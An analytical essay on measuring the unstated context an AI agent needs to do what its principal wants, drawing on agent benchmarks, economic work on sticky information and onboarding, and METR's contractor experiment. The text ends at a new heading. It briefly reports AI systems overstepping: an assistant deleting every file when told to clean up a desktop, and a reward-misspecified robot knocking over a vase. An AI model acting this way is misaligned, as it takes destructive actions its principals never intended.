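# Estimating how much unstated context an AI needs to do what its principal wants

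## What unstated context is and what would count as a measure of it

People who delegate work leave much of what matters out of the request. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone does a task. Unstated context is everything that affects whether the principal would accept the result but is not in the request. Colleagues rarely have trouble with this because they share a workplace and its history, but an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools) usually starts with neither. Employers have a similar problem with every new hire, and they already observe quantities that seem to reflect it, such as how long a newcomer takes to become useful, how much it cost to replace the predecessor, and how long the handover document was. Any of these might serve as a proxy (an easily observed quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe),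 depending on what exactly it would have to estimate.

### What a request leaves out

Suppose a sales manager writes to an analyst, "Please do the quarterly sales report from the usual data." A colleague with two years in the office knows that the usual data is the finance department's ledger export, because the sales dashboard, which looks more convenient, still counts cancelled orders. The colleague also knows that the company's financial year ends in January, and that two regions merged in May, so their figures from last year must be added together before any comparison. The report is for the manager's boss, who reads only the first page and wants to decide whether to hire for the northern office. It must leave out the individual commissions, which are in a spreadsheet in the same folder, and the head of finance must approve any figures before they leave the department. An equally well-trained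 analyst from outside would know none of this, and could produce an arithmetically correct report that the manager couldn't use.

The manager's request is underspecified because several results would satisfy its wording, but the principal would accept only some of them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent tasks with information deliberately removed, divides what can be missing into three domains. A goal gap concerns the result's final state, what the agent should deliver, and what counts as finished. In the example, this includes the boss's hiring decision and her habit of reading one page. A situation gap concerns the inputs and circumstances, such as the ledger, the financial year and the merged regions. (*AM-Bench* calls this domain "context", which is easy to confuse with unstated context as a whole.) A constraint gap concerns what the principal forbids,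 what needs approval and what must stay as it is, which includes the commissions and the sign-off.

Each gap can be an ambiguous phrase or an omission. In AM-Bench's sales report task, the full version identifies the authoritative source, the ambiguous version refers only to "available sources", and another version omits both the guidance on sources and the instructions for submitting the report. The difference matters because a careful reader can ask what "the usual data" means, but can't tell from the manager's message that an approval rule exists.

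In the definition above, acceptance has to mean acceptance by a principal who knows how the agent did the work. A report that drew on the commissions file might look faultless to a principal who didn't know the agent had used it. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues score the finished work separately from the agent's compliance with the constraints, and count a run as a success only if it passes on both.

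### Four ways to close a gap

An agent can guess unstated context from general knowledge, look it up, or ask the principal for it, or the principal can supply it in advance in a briefing. Guessing and looking things up require almost nothing from the principal and supply much of the context. Any competent analyst can guess that a sales report needs totals and a comparison with an earlier period. If the agent can open the folder containing last quarter's report, it can probably find the source, format and length there.

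The principal, or someone else who knows, has to supply whatever general knowledge and the available records cannot settle. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, in which the missing facts appear in neither the request nor the records and have to come from a human or simulated operator. The paper gives five reasons why records miss a fact: nobody wrote it down (the vans hold 60 crates at most), an accident has just happened, new information has arrived, a system has changed, or someone made a mistake in the records. When the records are mistaken, looking things up produces a confident error. In one example, a nurse's certificate has lapsed, but the records still list her for the visits that require it.

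The request "book a flight to London" leaves open the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that no amount of model capability can resolve these without outside input. That seems right for a first booking, but too strong once the agent has a record of the user's earlier bookings. In one of their experiments, the agent sees five earlier flight choices by the same user and can infer some preferences from them. Better access to history therefore lets the same model look up some of what it would otherwise have to ask. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that its assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model, and that intelligence alone does not determine how someone else would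 trade one value against another.

The amount of unstated context in a request is usually larger than the amount a particular agent still needs from its principal. The amount it needs depends on what the agent knows, which files it can open, and whether it realises there is something to look for.

### What the principal wants

All of this presupposes some account of what the principal wants beyond the words of the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, is a convenient source for one because OpenAI had to spell out for a machine what employees usually pick up on their own. It is not evidence of what principals in general want. The passages used here come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI updated in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

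OpenAI's guidance suggests three layers. The first is the result as the principal worded it. The second is the purpose, which OpenAI tells the model to infer from context, background knowledge and the user's history, taking plausible implicit goals and preferences into account. The third is the standing preferences and limits that apply to every task without being repeated, such as how much money or time the agent may spend, which data it may touch, and when it must stop for approval. As an example of a misunderstanding, OpenAI describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant has, in a sense, satisfied the first layer but violated the other two.

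The layers can diverge, and OpenAI limits how far a model may serve the deeper ones. The model should consider the user's long-term goals but never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user describes a conflict with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach that person but may not message the peer itself. In the sales report example, an analyst who has worked out that the real question is about hiring might add a line about the northern office's monthly trend. Replacing the quarterly report with a hiring recommendation would be overstepping, even if the recommendation were useful.

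Another of OpenAI's examples shows how an agent can learn the standing preferences with little effort from the principal. A user asks for a complete business trip to London, with flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and transfers. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and completion within 24 hours, and asks for corrections. The principal only needs to read a short list instead of writing a full briefing. The method depends on the agent thinking of the right items to list.

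### Tacit knowledge, sticky information and incomplete contracts

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1958 that skilled people follow rules they do not know they are following. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, gives the example of swimmers, who probably do not know that they stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely. Such tacit knowledge limits every briefing, because a principal cannot write down a rule that the principal has never noticed. Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice.

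von Hippel, an economist of innovation, proposed a broader concept that lends itself better to measurement. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the additional expense of moving it to a given place in a form that a given seeker can use. Tacit knowledge is one kind of sticky information, as von Hippel notes in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, but fully explicit information can be sticky too, because there is a lot of it, because the holder charges for it, or because the seeker lacks the background to use it. Stickiness therefore belongs to a pairing of information and seeker. The ledger's column headings are free to the accountant and expensive to the intern.

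Know-how can be expensive to transfer. Von Hippel cites a study by the economist David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how not already contained in equipment and blueprints took between 2 and 59 percent of total project costs, averaging 19 percent. Those were cooperative transfers between firms or sites, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of delegating an afternoon's work. But they show that the cost varies widely even among projects of broadly the same type, so relying on any single average could mislead.

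Von Hippel also reports a study that bears more directly on briefings, in which he and a colleague followed 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers who diagnosed them moved back and forth between the plant and their development laboratory about twice per problem on average, and seven times in some cases. No single fact they needed was hard to transfer, but nobody could tell which facts mattered until work on the problem had begun. A complete briefing in advance would have had to describe practically the whole plant. Software developers had a similar problem, because users often discovered what they needed only after trying a prototype. So there is some context that a principal cannot state until they have a draft to react to.

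Lawyers and economists have studied the same gap as a problem of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give several reasons why people do not write such contracts. The parties cannot think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the rest takes effort. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. The parties may also prefer to renegotiate later, when they expect to know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions AI designers write are incomplete for similar reasons, and that such misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

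Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because human contracts also contain implied terms, which law and custom supply and both parties can work out for themselves. Language models have made this case somewhat easier since 2018. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can presumably guess that people prefer their vases intact, so general knowledge now covers the ordinary implied term. Two variants in the paper are still hard. The boxes may hold medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase may be sacred to those same patients. General custom cannot settle these cases, so the agent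 needs to know about the particular room and people involved.

The contract literature also shows that a short request, often assumed to be careless, can be sensible. Leaving out a term makes sense when writing it down takes more effort than it is likely to save. A measure of unstated context should help a principal recognize those cases.

### The value of context

The quantity to estimate can be put in one line. For a given task and a given agent,

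value of context = E[quality | request and full context] − E[quality | request alone]

where E is the expected value, in practice the average over repeated attempts, and quality is the principal's informed judgement of the result across all three layers. The first term is an idealisation, given that some context surfaces only in response to a draft. An experimenter who supplies everything the principal can write down will measure something a little different.

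The formula is related to the value of information in decision theory. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification, traces that concept to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong and colleagues give a version for a single question. The agent holds a belief about what the user wants and works out the expected utility of the best action under that belief. It then works out the best action after each possible answer and averages the resulting utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer. The value of the question is this average minus the utility of acting at once, and the agent should ask only if that value exceeds the utility lost by asking.

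In the sales report example, suppose the analyst thinks it 70 percent likely that "the usual data" means the ledger and 30 percent likely that it means the dashboard. If a report from the wrong source is worthless, acting at once has an expected quality of 0.7. Asking which source is meant raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If the two sources barely differ and the wrong one still yields a report of quality 0.9, acting at once has an expected quality of 0.97, and the same question is worth 0.03. The analyst is equally unsure in both cases, so an agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below some threshold would treat them alike. Dong and colleagues object to such thresholds for this reason.

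The decision-theoretic value is the agent's own forecast, and it cannot be negative if the agent reasons consistently, since such an agent can always ignore an answer. But the difference between two sets of actual runs can be negative, because a real agent may follow an irrelevant instruction or lose track of the task in a long briefing.

Ask2Decide offers a particularly exact version of this measure because its tasks have computable optimal plans. Tang and colleagues score each plan by its loss, from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for an unworkable one. For each hidden fact, they find the single plan with the lowest worst-case loss across two worlds, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. That loss is the value of knowing the fact. The measure uses the worst case, whereas the formula above uses an average, but it shows two properties that any measure of context has to account for.

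A fact can matter a great deal to the principal and still be worthless as context. In a candy-blending task, the day's best possible profit is $2,800, but it would appear to be $3,250 with the outdated price of glucose syrup. The best blend is the same at either price, so an agent that never learns the new one loses nothing. The outdated price of maltose does lead to a different blend, so knowing the true price has a value of 0.093. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that an answer cannot have positive information value if it changes no belief, no authorisation and no action's value. The rule includes authorisation because permission may change what an agent is free to do without teaching it anything about the world.

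The other property is that the values of separate facts are not additive. In one of the routing tasks, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but the records list 11:40. This fact has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that already knows the other hidden facts. An unwritten limit of 25 minutes per ride has a value of 0 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 to one that already knows the other hidden facts. These values therefore cannot be calculated from the number of facts or words in a briefing.

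### Cost in time, money and words

The quantities that employers observe measure what it takes to acquire or transfer context, not the value of that context. Onboarding time is how long a new person takes to reach the output of established colleagues, measured in weeks or months. Turnover cost is everything an employer loses when a worker leaves and is replaced, measured in money. A handover document, written so that someone else can take over the work, has a length in words.

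Research on clarification treats the length of a message separately from its benefit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to a message up to a set number of words, 100 for the agent and 50 for the user. Beyond that limit, the penalty rises in proportion to the extra words until it reaches 1 at twice the limit. The benefit is how much the exchange improves the answer. The five-word instruction "Leave out the commissions file" might prevent a serious breach of confidence, while a forty-page manual on the dashboard would not help with a report that should not use the dashboard.

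Cost might still carry some information about value. An employer who knowingly spends three months' salary on bringing people up to speed presumably believes that what they learn is worth at least that much, so the spending is a rough lower bound on the employer's estimate of its value. The inference is weak if the employer has no choice about the cost or has never worked it out. It also applies to a whole job over several years, whereas an agent usually receives one task.

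### Three tests for a proxy

A usable proxy should first separate context from general skill. A newcomer may be slow because the office has many unwritten rules or because they are not very good at the work, and elapsed time alone does not distinguish the two. To separate them, researchers can compare people, or runs of the same model, that differ only in what they know. Tang and colleagues ran every model a second time with all the hidden facts supplied. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss on its first plan was 0.60 when it had to find the facts by asking and 0.03 when it had them from the start. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 0.82 and 0.26. DeepSeek is clearly the weaker planner, but missing information adds almost the same loss for both models, 0.57 and 0.56, which the raw scores alone would not show.

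Even this comparison will understate the value of context if the agent can't solve the problem anyway, because such an agent gains little from being given the facts. On a group of 17 larger tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 1.0 without the facts and still had a loss of 0.59 with them.

The proxy must also vary with the task. The manager's analyst may work on the sales report and then convert a spreadsheet to another format, which requires hardly any local knowledge. A single onboarding time for the job would give both tasks the same number. The value of context varies even within Ask2Decide, where every task is a planning problem with hidden facts. When the agent already knew the other facts, the most valuable single fact was worth 0.235 in the easiest group and 0.836 in the group of 17 larger tasks.

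Lastly, the proxy has to predict where AI systems fail. A proxy could pass the other two tests for human newcomers and still mislead about agents, because how sticky information is depends on who is seeking it. An agent can read in minutes a shared folder that would take a new employee a week, so human onboarding time probably overstates how hard it is for an agent to learn what is in the files. Onboarding time also leaves out what the employee picks up informally, such as hearing over lunch that the head of finance insists on approving all figures. To pass, a proxy should be highest on the tasks where agents improve most when given the missing context. This should hold for constraint gaps as well as for goal and situation gaps, which a newcomer notices sooner.

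## Outside contractors and maintainers on the same software issues

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how long the same tasks took maintainers, the staff who look after the code, and outside contractors who did not know the project. The tasks came from the software of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Three AI models also attempted the tasks. The sample is tiny, but it can be used to test a proxy because it has human times with and without context and AI results for the same tasks.

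### Low-context and high-context tasks

The comparison was a check on a larger project. METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted this curve:

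P(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task when t equals h.

Almost all of these tasks are low-context, meaning that someone new to them is at little disadvantage. The instructions are self-contained, and a program can score the result. Most paid work is more high-context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In their example, a maintainer fixing a bug remembers earlier bugs in the same package, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would rather have a quick patch or a thorough repair.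 The first two kinds of knowledge would fill a situation gap, and the third would fill a goal gap. Tasks range from low to high context, and METR wanted to know whether its results would carry over to ordinary work.

### Four pairs of times

Kwa and colleagues chose five recent issues (written requests for a fix or change) from an internal repository of code for analysing evaluation results. The models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

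Maintainers graded the work as they would a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging. A change scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small blemishes, and 1 if they could merge it as it stood. These scores are close to the principal's informed judgement, which automatic tests only approximate.

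The requests were short. Issue 1 was little more than an error message from a plotting step that could not find a file or directory. Issue 8, titled "Reweighting in bootstrapping", was one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty of a result by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data.) A maintainer presumably knew which weights the sentence referred to and where the code already used them.

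| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Excess time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | – | – | – |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 (slight variant of the task) | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | – |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

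Kwa and colleagues report the ratios. The last column, a further calculation from their times, shows excess time, which is the outsider's time on a task minus the insider's. The insider already has the context, and the outsider has similar general skill without it. The largest ratio is more than three times the smallest, but the largest excess time is only about one and a half times the smallest. The contractors seem to have spent roughly 80 extra minutes getting the context they lacked, whichever issue they took on.

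Three of the four maintainer times are 5 minutes, however, so the choice between the two readings depends almost entirely on Issue 8. On the three short issues, the contractors were about 16 times slower. At that rate, Issue 8 would have taken them more than five hours. If they instead needed a fixed amount of extra time, equal to the short-issue average of 76 minutes, it would have taken 96 minutes. The contractor spent 113 minutes, but the result scored only 0.25, so a finished version would have taken longer. Matching the ratio would have required another three and a half hours, which seems a lot for a change whose remaining faults were minor. The first part of Issue 9 would have been a much better test, because a contractor would need a little over five hours with the fixed extra time and more than sixty at the ratio, but there is no contractor time for it.

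Another result in the paper fits the idea that contractors spend a fixed amount of time getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from large open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. These estimates fell short of the contractors' times most severely on the easiest issues, where a fixed startup time would make up the largest share of the total.

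Reading the instructions explains only a small part of the 80 minutes. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts at their ordinary benchmark tasks and found that people spent 25 to 75 percent of a 5-to-15-minute task, or about eleven minutes at most, reading the instructions or working out how to submit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Such overhead may be one reason, since it lengthens the human time without making the task harder for a model.

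Missing context may not explain all of the excess. The contractors were skilled (METR's pool averaged about five years of relevant experience), but METR's staff may have been better at this kind of work. The maintainers may also have thought about some of the issues before starting on them.

### Which human time predicted the models' results

The three models were GPT-4o, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024. Their average scores follow, with the number of runs in brackets.

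| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 0.35 (5) | 0.45 (5) | 0.875 (6) |
| Issue 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, first part | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, second part | 0 (5) | 1 (5) | 0.85 (5) |
| Issue 10 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 11 | 0.02 (12) | 0 (11) | 0 (8) |

Kwa and colleagues conclude that these results fit the contractors' times reasonably well but not the maintainers'. The clearest case is issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers considered it the easiest of the set and finished it in under five minutes, while a contractor needed more than an hour and a half. The models failed it in every one of about 30 runs.

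A rough calculation for o1 shows the size of the discrepancy. Its time horizon was about 39 minutes, and the paper puts the length of task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time at a quarter to a sixth of the 50 percent horizon. Taking a fifth, the fitted curve gives o1 about an 85 percent chance on a 5-minute task and a 64 percent chance on a 20-minute one. Over the four issues with both human times, the maintainers' times therefore predict an average of about 0.8, and the contractors' times about 0.33. The actual average was 0.43. (Scores and success rates are not quite the same thing, but o1's were mostly near 0 or 1.)

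The individual tasks are more useful for judging a proxy. Apart from a trace of credit on Issue 11, the models scored only on Issue 1 and the second part of Issue 9, the two tasks where the contractors had the least excess time. The ratio wrongly ranks Issue 8 as the task where context matters least, though no model scored on it. Maintainer time doesn't separate Issue 11 from the two tasks the models could do, since all three took 5 minutes. Excess time therefore does best here, but only slightly. Two successes out of four would fall on the two lowest values by chance one time in six, and the contractors' plain times give the same order without any subtraction.

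The experiment also doesn't show that the models failed because they lacked context. Kwa and colleagues also read 32 failed o1 runs on their benchmark tasks and attributed half to the agent giving up early, often before it had looked at all the code it needed. An agent making an edit across ten files has many chances to stop too soon. The experiment has no second set of runs in which the same model gets the missing information, a control that Tang and colleagues included in Ask2Decide.

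Judging the work also took context. Maintainers' scores for the same submissions correlated at about 0.9, while contractors' scores correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a submission, and contractors took 8. Even if an agent always succeeded, a maintainer who delegated a 5-minute issue and spent 3.5 minutes checking the result would save hardly any time, although easier issues took less time to check.

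### The part of onboarding that an AI skips

Contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the tools and techniques in the code, and had questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program that tracks data versions and runs the steps of an analysis) or "what is bootstrapping again?" The models consistently knew these, but appeared to have trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

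A new employee has to learn both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the workplace. The general knowledge, such as how DVC works, would be equally useful at another firm that used the same tool. An AI agent already has most of this general knowledge, but it still has to learn local details, such as why the analysis weights its runs in a certain way and what sort of comment the maintainers want at the top of a file.

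Human onboarding time therefore overestimates what an agent lacks, by an amount that depends on the workplace. A firm that runs standard tools in a standard way might spend weeks teaching newcomers things a model already knows, while a firm that wrote all its own tools would teach little that a model knows. The 80 minutes include time spent on both general and workplace-specific knowledge, in unknown proportions. The general part is probably not negligible, since even on METR's low-context tasks people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of facts such as how to forward a network port. It would be easy to measure by hiring contractors who already know DVC and bootstrapping and seeing how much of the excess time remains.

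### How to read a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could do in 2 hours, rather than what an experienced person already familiar with the project could do. So an 8-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do what a professional does in an ordinary day at their own job. METR adds that its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

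One of the paper's main authors made related points in a January 2026 note for METR. A horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not how long the model can work alone. A principal cannot safely delegate everything shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

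Even among software tasks of similar length, success rates can differ widely from the average. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal can't tell from a task's length alone which of these groups it belongs to.

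Horizons have grown much longer since the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated assessment with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 60 times o1's.

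The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Differences in context between the people METR times could plausibly cause an error of that kind.

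Today's models would almost certainly do better on the six tasks from 2025, and Issue 11 may no longer be hard for any of them, but the gap between low-context and high-context work may not have closed. The November update included tasks that called for judgement, including designing new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Poor research judgement could explain this, but missing context could also explain some of it, because whether an evaluation is useful to METR depends partly on what its researchers already have and what they want to find out.

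### Context overhang

In a comment on the paper, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie drew an optimistic conclusion from the contractor experiment. He predicted that time horizons would rise sharply, then more smoothly, well above METR's trend at the time. His argument has five steps.

1. Onboarding helps people a great deal on high-context tasks. He takes a factor of ten as a rule of thumb from the contractor experiment and attributes most of it to time that the maintainers had already spent learning the project.
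2. Models take in information much faster than people do, but agents do not get to see what staff see. Albanie lists chat threads, emails, plans and priorities, transcripts of conversations, records of earlier work on the same server, and other issues in the repository. He calls this unused information a "context overhang".
3. Once agents have access to it, they will gain most of what people gain from onboarding, and perhaps more. No employee can know a hundred relevant repositories and ten thousand emails intimately, but a model might.
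4. Many long and economically valuable tasks are high-context.
5. METR's trend comes from low-context tasks. It will therefore be too conservative as the tasks get longer, provided they remain representative of real work.

Much of the information is in formats made for people, and opening it to an agent creates security risks. Albanie expects employers to overcome these obstacles because the information is valuable. He expects a sharp rise followed by diminishing returns, because the most useful sources would come first.

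Horizons rose faster than the older trend, starting with o3 soon after the paper's first results. That supports his forecast but not his explanation, because o3 worked on the same low-context task suite, without any staff emails. To test his explanation, an experiment would have to vary what the agent can see.

The third step is the most doubtful, because much of what staff know is not in any record. Epoch AI, a research group, made this point in 2025 when it asked why models with hour-long horizons had not taken over email, although most emails take less than an hour to write. To answer a message about a possible job, a model would need to know the recipient's schedule and whether the job interests them. Access to a calendar would give it the schedule. To follow up on an earlier conversation, it would need a record of that conversation, and recording conversations raises problems of privacy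 and of what colleagues will tolerate.

Some context does not exist until somebody does the work. The programmer ezyang (2026) argues that an agent, like a human engineer, can get the experience of putting a feature into production only by doing it, however long that takes. Reading speed doesn't help. Von Hippel's engineers had the same difficulty with the circuit-board machines.

An agent with access to ten thousand emails also has to search them at the right moment to benefit from them. In one of METR's benchmark tasks, the instructions mentioned that a local file documented an interface, but the agents typically guessed at the interface first and read the file only after an error. Those were older models, and newer ones may be better at this.

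The other dispute is about how the insider's advantage changes with the length of the task. People who discussed the experiment online argued that it must shrink as tasks get longer, because the maintainers were applying months of accumulated knowledge to jobs of a few minutes. They guessed that a task that takes an insider a month might take an outsider two months, or perhaps six in a particularly difficult field, but not the 5 to 18 months that the ratios would imply. This seems sensible, since an outsider on a long task has time to learn and use what they learn.

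If the guesses are about right, the ratio falls from about 16 for a 5-minute issue to about 2 for a month-long project, while the excess time rises from about 80 minutes to a month. The outsider has to understand only a small part of the code to fix a small issue, but most of it to complete a long project. The near-constant 80 minutes would then apply only to small issues in one repository and wouldn't predict the excess time on larger jobs.

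The choice of conversion makes a large difference when a principal translates a horizon into their own working time. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a contractor new to the codebase 40 hours. Dividing by the experiment's ratios gives a maintainer's time as 2 to 7 hours, subtracting 80 minutes gives nearly 39, and dividing by two gives 20. For tasks this long, the factor of two is probably the best of the three, although it is the only one nobody has measured.

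An advantage that shrinks as tasks get longer also weakens Albanie's forecast for long tasks. If full access to a firm's records let an agent skip everything an outsider has to learn, it could gain a factor of ten or more on small issues but only about two on a month-long project. At the current pace, horizons double in less than four months anyway. The access would still save the most hours on long projects, so it could be well worth paying for even if it didn't cause much of a jump in the trend.

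Albanie asked for a detailed study comparing how long people take to onboard with how long they take to do the task, to predict how agents will do on high-context work. The study would need tasks that take from a few minutes to several weeks, and researchers would need to time outsiders both when they arrive and after they have settled in. Testing the same agents with and without the staff's records would then show how much of the gain people get from settling in carries over to agents.

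## How long new hires take to reach full output

The study Albanie asked for would begin with how long people take to settle into a job. Economists and software researchers have measured this in several occupations by tracking new workers' output until it matches that of established colleagues. Some of these studies also indicate roughly how much of a newcomer's shortfall comes from not knowing the workplace.

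### From an output curve to one number

An output curve plots what a newcomer produces against the time since hiring. The curve shows the onboarding time, and also how far the newcomer's output fell short of established colleagues' until then. The area between the curve and the established level takes both into account:

area = Σ (1 − yₜ / y*)

Here yₜ is the newcomer's output in week t and y* is the established weekly output. The sum runs over the weeks until the newcomer catches up, and the result is in weeks of full output.

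Suppose the analysts in the sales office normally finish 10 short reports a week, and a new analyst starts like this:

| Week | Reports finished | Share of full output | Shortfall in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The analyst needs five weeks to catch up, and the office loses 2.1 weeks of full output. Another newcomer who finishes 9 reports a week for five weeks and 10 a week after that has the same onboarding time, but the office loses only 0.5 weeks of full output.

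The area is the newcomer's total excess time across all their work. In the first five weeks, the new analyst finishes 29 reports. A colleague would have finished them in 2.9 weeks, so the excess is 2.1 weeks. The figure is therefore comparable with the excess times from METR's contractor experiment, although it covers a whole period instead of one task. It leaves out the time colleagues spend answering questions, and it leaves out mistakes unless the employer counts only acceptable work as output.

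### Windshield installers

In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) followed installers at Safelite, then the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. Each installer typically drove to the customer and worked alone, so the company knew how much each one produced. Its monthly records from January 1994 to July 1995 covered 1,225 new hires from their first day.

Weak installers tended to leave early, so average output would rise with length of service even if nobody learned anything. Shaw and Lazear therefore compared each worker's output with the same worker's output in later months. A simple average of everyone with the same length of service gave a curve more than 50 percent steeper in the early months.

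Safelite was switching from hourly wages to piece rates at the time. The table below shows the regression coefficients as shortfalls from the later level of output.

| Month | Shortfall of hourly hires | Shortfall of piece-rate hires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 35% |
| 2 | 24% | 13% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% |
| 4 | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 6 | 5% | −3% |

Months 7 to 12 add another 0.17 months for the hourly hires, bringing the area to about 1.2 months of full output, or five weeks, compared with about 0.6 months for the piece-rate hires. Both groups did the same job for the same company, so they presumably lacked the same context. The difference must come from something else, such as who took the job or how hard they worked at first. Shaw and Lazear note that rising effort could explain part of the steeper curve under hourly pay.

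The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the established level. In another regression, which uses only months on hourly pay, the first-month shortfall is 62 percent and the area comes to 4.2 months. Few new hires can have spent more than a year on hourly pay before the switch, so the later level in this regression is probably unreliable. (The paper's best-known figure, that output is 53 percent higher after a year, averages this 62 percent with 37 percent for piece-rate workers. Judging by the coefficients, both numbers are first-month shortfalls, in which case the actual rise was larger.)

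Output peaked in the second year and declined over the following years, from 2.9 to 2 windshields a day on piece rates. Shaw and Lazear think boredom is a more plausible reason than fading skill.

Shaw and Lazear had data from only one company, so they could not separate what installers learned about Safelite from what they learned about installing windshields. Most of the learning was probably about installing windshields, since that work is much the same at any company. Weiss found a similar pattern among newly hired production workers, who improved a great deal in their first few months but not noticeably after six months. Shaw and Lazear expect learning to take longer in more complex jobs.

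### Software developers

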